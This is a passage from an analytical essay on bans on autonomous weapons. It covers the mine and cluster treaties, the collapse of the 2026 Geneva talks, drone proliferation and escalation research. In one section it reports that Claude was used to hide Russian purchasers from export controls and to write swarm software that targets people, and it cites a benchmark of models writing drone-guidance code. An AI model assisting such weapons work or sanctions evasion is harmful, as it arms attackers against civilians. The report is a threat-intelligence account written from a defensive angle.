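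Their governments gave similar reasons. They judged the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, and they wanted their forces free to use any weapon that might help defend the border. Russia had joined neither treaty and was using both weapons in Ukraine. In the two-state game described earlier, the worst outcome for a state is to obey the ban while the other does not, and these governments had decided they were in that position.

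Ukraine also tried to leave the mine treaty. In July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty, but the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a member that withdraws during a war stays bound until the war ends. The drafters evidently foresaw that states would want to leave when they most wanted the weapon. The clause does not physically stop a state from using mines, and by then Ukraine was already fighting an enemy that used them on a vast scale.

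These withdrawals are good evidence for opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons, but for a narrower claim than Galliott's. About 160 states are still in the mine treaty, and the five that left did so openly, without having cheated. The treaty's history suggests that a ban can last for decades with great powers outside it, but that members may leave once they expect to fight one of those powers.

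### What separates the bans that lasted

Four conditions explain most of this record, though five cases are too few to prove a rule. A ban lasts longer when members give up little military advantage by obeying it, when everyone can tell what it forbids, when an enemy could retaliate in kind, and when using the weapon brings disgrace.

| Weapon | Military value lost by obeying | How clear the line is | Could the enemy answer in kind? | Stigma | Result |
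|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines attacking merchant ships | Very high | Clear | Yes | Faded in wartime | Collapsed |
| Poison gas | Low against protected troops | Clear | Often not | Strong | Mostly held |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Fairly clear | Yes | Strong | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines | High on a long land border | Clear | Members could not | Strong, now weaker near Russia | Held for most members |
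| Cluster munitions | High against massed troops | Fairly clear | Members could not | Strong among members | Held for members only |
| Offensive autonomous weapons | High where jamming is heavy | Unclear | Yes, and quickly | Weak so far | No ban yet |

A weapon's military value seems to matter most in whether a ban on it holds. The submarine rule was clear and nearly universal, and Germany had every reason to expect retaliation, but the rule still failed. Autonomous weapons are probably less valuable than submarines were in 1939, because an army that gave them up could still use piloted drones, fibre-optic links and terminal guidance. But they become more valuable as jamming increases, and armies are jamming more. A ban that seemed easy to obey in 2015 would put Ukraine or Russia at a much greater disadvantage now.

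The line is also harder to draw than for any of the older weapons, because autonomy may be only a matter of software. The cluster munitions convention adds a further complication, since it exempts munitions with fewer than ten large explosives if, among other conditions, each can detect and attack a single target. This makes the German SMArt 155 artillery shell legal, although it releases two charges that look for armoured vehicles with infrared and radar sensors. The negotiators treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a safeguard for civilians, because a charge that aims at a tank is less likely to litter a field with duds. Many campaigners could accept this, since they mainly object to weapons that hunt people or roam widely, but it makes a simple taboo on machines that select targets hard to sustain.

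Reciprocity favours a ban more than the other conditions do. Fear of retaliation helped keep gas off the battlefields of the Second World War because each side had stocks ready. An army could likewise answer a violation quickly by making its own piloted drones autonomous. But reciprocity works only if both sides begin by holding back. Russia has reportedly used autonomous drones already, and Ukraine says it is testing its own.

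Stigma is the condition most open to change. Campaigners against landmines could show people who had lost legs long after a war had ended. But the victims of an autonomous drone look no different from those of a piloted one, and it may take months of forensic work to tell them apart. Surveys show unease about machines that kill without human intervention, but that unease is much weaker than the disgust people feel about poison gas.

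### Why blinding lasers are a poor precedent

Supporters of a pre-emptive ban cite the laser protocol more than any other treaty, because governments agreed on it before armies had deployed the weapon. The comparison fails on three of the four conditions. Blinding lasers added almost nothing to what armies could already do, their purpose was usually plain from their design, and deliberately blinding people disgusted the public and many officers. Autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon and hard to see from outside, and some people hope it will save lives. A ban now would also not be fully pre-emptive.

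The comparison with blinding lasers fits a narrower ban better. The protocol outlawed only lasers designed to blind people, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A treaty could similarly prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack people, as the Red Cross proposes, and leave them legal against tanks and radars. Armies would still have many other ways to kill enemy soldiers, as they did without blinding lasers, but these would not replace autonomous weapons as fully. An infantryman dug in behind heavy jamming is hard to reach with a piloted drone, and artillery costs more and hits more of what is nearby. The laser protocol is therefore a possible model for a treaty's wording, but gives little reason to expect the same compliance.

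### The expert report of September 2026

The CCW, which produced the laser ban, has hosted talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. From 2024 to 2026 its expert group had a mandate to write "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). This let delegates discuss the wording of rules without committing governments that opposed a treaty to one.

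Even arranging the meetings could be difficult. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, describes an annual CCW meeting that lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to adopting the report, because the president had been nominated on the condition that the meeting use this shortened format.

On 1 September 2026, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations and urged states to adopt it as it stood or strengthen it. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's later remarks to delegates in a UN (2026) transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the talks, announced an agreement among 128 states. It also reports that campaigners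 accused leading countries of stalling.

Negotiators reached consensus by weakening the text. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks, that American and Russian representatives had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. The two governments disagreed on much else, but both wanted a weaker text.

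### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and at the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November they were to decide whether to turn the experts' text into a treaty. Support had been growing. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising the Guardian, reports that 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, called in October for a strict mandate. An Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol ready that year. Britain did not sign the statement. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

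The American and Russian positions partly overlapped. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist, and largely wanted each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war, according to the Guardian. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that any rules must balance humanitarian concerns against defence needs. Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding instrument.

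Russia used procedure as well as argument. On the eve of the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda.

The most detailed account of what followed comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who favours a treaty. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority early in the week, but opponents then weakened it piece by piece:

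1. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Another qualified sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only where necessary.
2. On Friday afternoon the text referred to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. Later versions called for an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
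3. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Whether it would be binding was now an open question, but Russia still refused, reportedly because of "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

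Delegates said in the corridors that the Russians had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), also drawing on the Guardian, reports that the session ended just before five in the morning. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Governments will decide only afterwards whether it is a binding protocol.

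Reports differ on who was most to blame. The Guardian stresses Russian objections, while *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) names the United States among the opponents of a mandate for a ban. Løvold blames both countries but says Russia turned down the last versions. It is unknown whether the United States would have accepted the word "negotiate" if Russia had.

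The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. This is partly right, because the old mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But any government can still refuse to adopt the draft in 2028, or refuse to make it binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate, which seems a fairer assessment.

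### What the veto does and doesn't prove

A sceptic could point out that after 12 years of talks, the leading military powers had refused even to promise negotiations. Nasu and Korpela expected the states investing most in these weapons to stay out of a treaty, and in November two of the most important acted as Nasu and Korpela had predicted. The outcome also weakens the case made by the signatories of the 2015 letter, which depended on every major power holding back.

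The failure of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to agree on a ban is weak evidence about what most states would accept, or whether they would obey a treaty they joined. One objection from the CCW's 128 members is enough to block a proposal, so the result would have been the same if the other 127 had wanted a ban. If each member had only a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72 percent. Real governments do not act independently, and great powers object more often than small ones, but the calculation shows how a proposal with broad support can still fail.

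But the veto doesn't fully explain the failure in Geneva. The CCW adopted the laser ban in 1995 under the same rule, with American, Russian and Chinese support. No state blocked it because the weapon mattered little to anyone who could have used it. The Guardian says the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, which is nearly right (a 2003 protocol deals with clearing up unexploded munitions). Such a long gap suggests that powerful states now have more to lose from its proposals. The failure is best understood as evidence that Russia and the United States value autonomous weapons, or at least the freedom to build them. That supports the sceptics' view of great powers but not Galliott's view of treaties.

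Russia's argument about existing law doesn't explain the final hours of the talks well either. A government that believes the law already prohibits the worst autonomous weapons should lose little by repeating those prohibitions in a protocol. It might object to particular wording for fear that other states would interpret the new text more strictly than the old law, but Russia reportedly refused to mention prohibitions at all.

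### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that governments serious about limits will have to pursue them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and there are two precedents. In 1996 CCW members agreed only on partial limits on mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban, and 122 of them did. Norway began a similar process in early 2007 after CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a cluster munitions treaty, and 107 states adopted a treaty text in Dublin in May 2008. Both processes admitted only governments that accepted the goal, so no government could veto it.

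The UN General Assembly offers another route to a treaty because it decides by vote. In July 2017, a conference it convened adopted a ban on nuclear weapons with 122 votes in favour, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. On autonomous weapons, the Assembly has so far mostly referred the matter back to the CCW talks in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes a resolution from that year urging the CCW's members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiation".

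Enough states are interested for a treaty to come into force. The mine treaty did so after 40 ratifications, and in November 98 states were open to negotiating binding rules. But many of them wanted a treaty that included the great powers, and voting for negotiations in Geneva does not commit France or Germany to a ban that their American ally rejects. The cluster munitions convention eased this problem for allies by allowing members to fight alongside non-members that use the weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need the same clause.

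Such a treaty would give members a definite rule, end the production of banned weapons on their territory, and perhaps build the stigma that autonomous weapons lack. It might also influence countries that don't join, as the mine treaty seems to have influenced the United States for 25 years. It would not restrain Russia in Ukraine, and its members would still face armies that had not signed. It could also weaken the CCW talks in Geneva, the main forum where Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel discuss rules for these weapons. But a separate treaty and the CCW can coexist. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a weaker protocol on cluster munitions in the CCW, which would have permitted weapons that the 2008 convention had banned. About 50 states blocked it using the CCW's consensus rule, which had frustrated their own efforts five years earlier.

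It is harder to keep the countries most likely to need the weapon in the treaty. Allowing autonomous attacks on tanks would help, since a country facing an armoured invasion would give up less by joining. But the five countries that left the mine treaty wanted to regain a weapon that targets people, so even a ban only on autonomous weapons that target people might lose members along Russia's border first.

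## Whether a ban would slow the spread of these weapons

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter called autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They worried less about the first armies to get them than about the terrorists, warlords and dictators who would get them later. A ban that the great powers did not join could still be useful if it slowed that spread.

The history of the Kalashnikov partly supports this hope. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, Simpson attributed the rifle's success largely to geopolitics. The Soviet Union armed its favoured insurgents with it, and after the Soviet collapse the rifles turned up in failed states and dictatorships. If autonomous weapons spread in the same way, the main danger would be governments that mass-produce them and hand them out. A treaty could help if those governments joined. Simpson nevertheless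 wanted regulation and arms control instead of a ban.

### What has spread since 2015

Armed drones have spread about as quickly as the signatories feared. Countries are making and exporting them at much higher rates than before, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reports in *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, which covers 2025. The analyst Dan Gettinger has listed more than 200 types of one-way attack drone, including older models, according to Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem*. This category covers loitering munitions and simpler drones that fly to a fixed point and explode.

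Israel sells the most loitering munitions, according to JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*, and INSS's *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)* lists five major Israeli manufacturers. Iran, Turkey, Russia, Ukraine, Poland and the United States also make them. Buyers range from Argentina to Estonia, according to Gettinger's *One way attack* (2023). American production was modest by the standards of the war in Ukraine. The Florida company Aevex had reportedly delivered 5,000 Phoenix Ghost munitions to Ukraine by December 2024, at a peak rate of about 230 a month, according to European Security & Defence's *Loitering munitions production scaling kicks into higher gear* (2025).

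Fewer of these weapons use AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, using public data for 2019 to 2024, list Russia's Lancet and Geran-2, Iran's Ababil-5, Turkey's Kargu and Ukraine's Saker Scout as deployed drones with AI or uncrewed capabilities. They may not all choose their own targets in combat.

Armed groups have taken up drones too. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, reports in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 armed groups, including insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, had used drones in attacks in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The Colombian defence ministry counted 333 in 2025, so the exact totals are doubtful, but both counts rise steeply.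 In Africa, ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in 2025, almost triple the previous year's number.

Some groups build their own drones. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) describes how groups in Myanmar make them from commercial parts, using open-source knowledge they share with each other. Other groups get drones from governments, much as insurgents once got Kalashnikovs. Iran has supplied Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In Sudan, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces get drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to ACLED data in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even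 deadlier for civilians* (2026).

None of these counts separates autonomous drones from piloted ones, and many of the drones are commercial models that armed groups have adapted. The signatories were right about cheap flying weapons, but their prediction about autonomous ones has not yet come true for armed groups. The ban proposed in the 2015 letter exempted remotely piloted drones, so it would have allowed most of the weapons that have spread.

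### Why controls on parts leak

The Jetson Orin, the Nvidia computer that investigators found in Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, is a civilian product for robots and machine vision. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The Insider reports that Nvidia told The New York Times it cannot track each module after the first sale. Ukrainian intelligence also found one in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, after Western governments had imposed broad restrictions on exports to Russia.

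Export licences work well for fighter jet engines, which have few buyers and no legitimate private use, but less well for robotics modules, which have thousands of lawful buyers who can resell them. American officials have named China and Hong Kong as major transit points, and Ukraine says that about 60 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the American AI company Anthropic, describes a buyer at a Moscow design bureau who used the company's model, Claude, to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and to write enquiries that hid the real customers. Anthropic found this hard to detect because each request looked like routine office work.

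The quantities are also small. At an assumed $300 each, computers for 10,000 drones would cost $3 million, which is little for a government at war and affordable for a rich cartel. Controls still raise the price. If smugglers charged double for the computer, a drone that cost $500 without it would go from $800 to $1,100, an increase of more than a third, while the cost of a cruise missile would hardly change. Parts controls are therefore more like a tax than a barrier, and they fall most heavily on armies that want huge numbers of cheap drones. A group that wanted ten computers would pay only $3,000 more.

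### Drone software written with AI

Anyone can buy a camera and a small computer, but until recently only scarce engineers could make them guide a weapon. Anthropic's report suggests this is changing. In mid-May 2026 a small team in Russia began using Claude to write and test software for a swarm of small attack drones. The team designed the drones to select targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. It tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. The team claimed to have money from Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged that the team's members were probably freelancers. Anthropic banned the accounts.

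The case suggests that a ban could not keep this technology inside a few national laboratories. It is weaker evidence that anyone can now build such weapons, because Anthropic says the people behind its weapons-development cases already had relevant expertise and hardware. Anthropic also knows only about the users it detected.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives a better idea of how much help AI provides. It describes a simulation in which AI models wrote software to steer a small drone into a vehicle. Each model had twelve launches per trial and could improve its code after each launch. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80 percent of its launches and a moving one on 47 percent. When the car's colour blended into the background, the rate fell to 8 percent, and no model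 could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. Across all settings, Opus 5 hit the target on 20 percent of launches, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did so on 1.6 percent.

The simulation gave the software a target that was already marked, so it tested terminal guidance and not the harder job of finding a lawful target. Even so, the trend supports the view that a ban would come too late. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview that models were much worse at this kind of work a year earlier. Although a company can close an account, it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, so Kimi K3's poor score is reassuring only until a better downloadable model appears. Anthropic expects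 access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

### Two conclusions from the same facts

Many critics of a ban argue that it would bind only the law-abiding. In The Daily Signal's *Why the Effort to Ban 'Killer Robots' in Warfare Is Misguided*, Thomas Callender, then at the Heritage Foundation, called any ban "symbolic at best", because rogue states and armed groups would build the weapons anyway. Simpson thought a ban might hold for advanced weapons, which need visible industries and test programmes, but not for the kind "you can build in your basement". He thought Western governments should prepare to defend against these weapons, since they would face them with or without a ban, and that stopping a swarm would take another swarm.

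Stuart Russell accepts that people could build these weapons in basements, but he still wants a ban because he thinks the real barrier is mass production. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he said that colleagues who work on drones thought they could build, as a class project, one that finds and kills a particular person. He expects that without a ban, companies will make such weapons openly until they are as easy to get as assault rifles.

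Simpson considers whether somebody can build one such weapon, while Russell considers who can build thousands. Both can be right, because an attacker who wants 10,000 low-end weapons still needs a factory. Callender does not address this difference in scale. Callender's argument shows that a ban would not stop every criminal, but a criminal's choices depend partly on what lawful companies have already designed, tested and sold.

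Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, doubts parts of both arguments. He told Breaking Defense that small drones are vulnerable to jamming, microwaves, nets and bullets. Writing about *Slaughterbots*, the 2017 film that Russell helped to make, he accepted that terrorists can already get the basic technology but questioned the assumption that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from them, according to Mind Matters (2018). That doubt is reasonable where governments want to keep such weapons from armed groups. But Iran arms such groups on purpose, and Russell (2022) points out that Turkish Kargu drones were used in Libya despite a complete UN arms embargo.

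### Ten drones and ten thousand

Suppose a workshop makes ten drones a week, and 30 percent of them can hit an undefended target. A factory tests its drones, and 80 percent of them can, a success rate that Russell thinks is perfectly adequate by military standards. Both kinds of drone use a $300 computer. All the other figures are invented, including the 100 drones that the defence can shoot down before it runs out of ammunition.

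| | Ten home-made drones | Ten thousand factory-made drones |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the computers | $3,000 | $3 million |
| Time to build | One week | Four days, in a country that makes a million drones a year |
| Hits with no defence | 3 | 8,000 |
| Hits against the defence | 0 | 7,920 |

The factory's attack has 1,000 times as many drones as the workshop's but gets more than 2,600 times as many hits, because its drones are more reliable. A defence that stops the workshop's attack completely hardly affects the factory's. The workshop would need 19 years to build 10,000 drones, and even the Phoenix Ghost line at its peak rate would have needed more than three and a half years. Money is a smaller obstacle than the production line, explosives, testing and storage.

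A ban would do little about the ten home-made drones. They could still kill a politician or a witness who has no defence, and the police would have to deal with them as they deal with home-made bombs. The case for a ban depends on the second column. But home-made production can also grow. The groups in Myanmar share designs, and a hundred workshops each making ten drones a week would reach 10,000 in ten weeks. These drones would probably be less reliable than a factory's, but if 30 percent of them succeeded, that would still be 3,000.

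### When the United States restricted its drone exports

The United States has already tried to limit the spread of large armed drones by applying the Missile Technology Control Regime to them. The regime, a 1987 arrangement among supplier countries, restricts exports of systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. Only three countries had armed drones before 2011, according to research from the University of Pennsylvania and Texas A&M University summarised in DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020). China, which is outside the regime, then supplied 11 customers. By 2017 more than 30 countries had armed drones or were developing them, according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017).

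Turkey then overtook China. CNAS counted 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of the sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. The United States loosened its reading of the rules in July 2020 but still rarely exported armed drones. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), updated in November, lists 24 countries that have got their first large, reusable armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. Small Wars Journal records African purchases of 587 Chinese drones, 325 Israeli, 291 Turkish and 247 American. Only 29 of the American drones date from after 2020.

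CNAS blames American restraint for the rise of these competitors and says that it reduced Washington's influence over how drones spread. Restraint is probably part of the explanation, but International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) reports that Turkey's best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, generally costs less or performs better than its rivals, so some buyers would have chosen it anyway. The case shows that one country's restraint cannot prevent a weapon from spreading once others can make it. It does not show that restraint made the spread worse, because more American sales would also have put more armed drones into the world. Restraint may have delayed the spread somewhat while very few countries could make them.

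The regime's strictest controls also do not cover the weapon that came to matter most, Turkey's TB2 drone. Turkey has belonged to the regime since 1997, but the TB2 carries far less than the 500-kilogram threshold for those controls. A treaty on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way if it were written for large aircraft while factories were making small quadcopters.

### What a shared treaty could change

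The export case is weaker evidence about a treaty that many states join, because no such treaty covered armed drones. SIPRI notes that there is still no dedicated, binding instrument for them. American restraint also did not reduce demand, because countries that could not buy from the United States bought from China or Turkey instead. A treaty that banned possession would stop its members from buying, leaving outside suppliers with a smaller market.

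Anti-personnel mines are the best evidence that a ban can slow the spread of a weapon. By the Landmine Monitor's count, more than 50 countries once made them, and only about a dozen still do. The international trade in factory-made mines has almost disappeared. The mine ban treaty cut the supply from factories, as Russell would hope. But as Simpson would expect, armed groups in several wars have made their own, and these improvised mines have caused a large share of recent casualties.

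A ban's effect on supply depends on who joins. If treaty members used to make a share *m* of the world's autonomous weapons, and outsiders replace a fraction *f* of the lost production, total supply falls by *m*(1 − *f*). If outsiders replace half, supply falls by 30 percent when members made 60 percent of the weapons, and by 10 percent when they made 20 percent. If outsiders replace everything, supply does not fall. Turkey and China more than replaced the armed drones that the United States did not sell, so *f* was at least 1 in that case. A ban on possession should make *f* smaller, but the American and Russian positions in Geneva suggest that *m* would be small too.

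Production is concentrated, so a few governments have a lot of power over how far these weapons spread. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) lists Turkey, China, the United States, Iran and Israel as the leading drone exporters, with Russia trying to catch up. A treaty might slow commercial sales considerably if Turkey and China joined, even without the others. It would do much less to stop a government that refused to sign and armed its allies.

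Russell's comparison with mines also overlooks the role of software. A mine is a physical object, but new software could make a piloted drone autonomous, and a ban would leave the factories for piloted drones running. Because AI can write much of that software, a ban would probably delay autonomous versions of ordinary attack drones only briefly. The length of the delay depends mainly on how long reliable target recognition remains difficult.

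A ban could do more against the tiny anti-personnel drones that Russell fears most. Nobody could fly thousands of them at once, so armies would have less reason to build factories for a legal, piloted version. Russell notes that a ban limited to small weapons would let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so they would have less to lose by accepting it. If no government had mass-produced the small drones, the black market he expects would have only drones made in workshops to sell.

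## Whether autonomous weapons make war more likely

Critics fear that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for war, meaning how much provocation or expected gain it takes before a government uses force. This fear rests on three possible mechanisms, each of which needs its own evidence. Governments may start wars more readily when their own soldiers stay at home. Armies may attack more often during a war because they lose less in each attack. Opposing machines may also react to each other faster than people can intervene, turning a small incident into a battle nobody ordered.

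A simple product connects these mechanisms to civilian harm:

expected civilian deaths = expected number of wars × attacks per war × civilian deaths per attack

Arkin hopes robots will reduce deaths per attack. The three mechanisms would raise the number of wars, the number of attacks, or both.

### Wars without casualties at home

Voters in democracies dislike seeing their soldiers killed, which gives leaders a reason to avoid war. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), warned that armed drones may weaken this restraint by making force look less risky to the government using it.

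Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested the idea on more than 3,000 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant read a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The story described a drone strike, an air strike by piloted aircraft or an attack by ground troops, and gave one of four goals: fighting terrorists, stopping mass killings, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, or saving a friendly government from overthrow. About 300 people read each of the 12 versions. The stories were assigned at random, so differences in the answers should come from the stories and not from the readers.

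Participants preferred drones to ground troops for all four goals, and to piloted aircraft for every goal except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. Average answers all fell between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as men's and women's support differed. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

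Even this modest effect may be exaggerated. People who read that the president is sending drones may guess that the place is unusually dangerous for troops, and so may imagine a different war than they would if he were sending troops. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) ran three new experiments in which participants learned that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for the two kinds of attack no longer differed.

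This seriously weakens the simplest version of the argument, but autonomous weapons could still make war more likely. The participants judged an attack before it happened, and soldiers' deaths do most of their political damage afterwards, as they add up. A president who expects that damage may avoid a war that the public would approve of at the start. Leaders and officials also have their own views. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017) reports on a survey in which experts and the public answered similar questions. According to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, almost 70 percent were willing to send drones into contested territory, and the choice between drones and crewed aircraft significantly affected decisions to start or escalate a conflict.

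All these experiments concern piloted drones. Walsh and Schulzke point out that autonomy would add no protection for pilots already far from the battlefield. That applies to a Reaper crew in Nevada but not to quadcopter pilots in Ukraine, who work a few kilometres from the front, where the enemy hunts them. Autonomous weapons might also take over jobs that still need soldiers, especially where jamming keeps piloted drones away. A government planning an invasion might then expect to lose fewer soldiers. A government that only wants to bomb a weak enemy from a distance can already do so safely, so autonomy would hardly change its decision.

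Autonomy might also make a war less popular, since machines that kill by themselves were the least liked option in all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed. Their 2026 survey experiment, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, responds to earlier experiments that questioned mostly Americans, often about attacks on terrorists, which may inflate approval. This concern is justified, because Walsh and Schulzke's participants were most willing to attack terrorists.

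Fear of casualties also restrains some governments more than others. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so a weapon that spared Russian soldiers would remove a restraint that has not been very strong. The effect on the likelihood of war should be greatest in democracies that worry about casualties.

### More attacks once a war has begun

The American campaign in Pakistan is a good test of whether drones lead to more attacks. The United States carried out no more than four drone strikes there in any year before 2008, then about 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010. It could hardly have sent crewed bombers or soldiers into Pakistan that often, because losing a single pilot would have caused a crisis with a country that was officially an ally.

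But the same drones had been available for several years before the increase. Until early 2008, Washington allowed a strike only when it had located a particular militant leader. It then began to allow strikes on groups of armed men who behaved like militants, as long as no civilians were nearby. Strikes later fell to about 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, when officials tightened procedures. Drones made the campaign possible, but the rules strongly influenced the number of attacks.

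The number of drones in Ukraine has become enormous. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more, according to a Reuters report cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. But some drone attacks replace other attacks. An army that sends a drone at a trench instead of ten artillery shells has not necessarily attacked more often, and it may have done less damage to the village behind the trench. Altmann and Sauer (2017), who want a ban, accept in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that a low price does not by itself make armies more likely to use a weapon.

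Autonomy should affect the number of attacks more than the decision to start a war, because the number of pilots would no longer limit how many attacks an army can make. Nobody knows how many more attacks it would make, because the few reported cases are too uncertain to count. Small Wars Journal describes a test in which, according to a Ukrainian drone developer, drones had full authority to choose and kill targets, but Ukraine has not confirmed that the test took place.

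### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Removing people from weapons may also prevent wars, because a government that has lost only a machine can more easily choose not to retaliate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran shot down an American navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs. President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference".

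Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this contrast in an experiment. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis, in which an invented country, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an uncrewed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that the four people on board had been killed.

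All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and two of them would also have sent troops across the border to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Seven games is a tiny sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, the chance that those were the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35.

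A larger survey supports the findings of the war games. Lin-Greenberg asked 158 American officers to choose among five responses to a similar incident, from doing nothing to a limited air strike. On average they chose milder responses when the enemy had shot down a drone than when it had shot down a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot had been rescued, so they were not reacting only to a death.

Lin-Greenberg's finding should carry over well to autonomous aircraft, because they have no crew to lose either. It is the best evidence against the assumption that uncrewed weapons always make crises worse. But it covers only half of the problem, because in a separate war game he found that leaders who expect little retaliation may be readier to shoot down a rival's drones. Lin-Greenberg's *Game of Drones* concludes overall that drones make clashes between states more frequent but less intense. In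 a later book, quoted by Space Daily, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder".

The games also concerned an unarmed drone that the enemy destroyed. If an armed drone kills people on the other side, their government will have as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had killed them. Lin-Greenberg adds that repeated drone losses might provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones. One of his teams threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.

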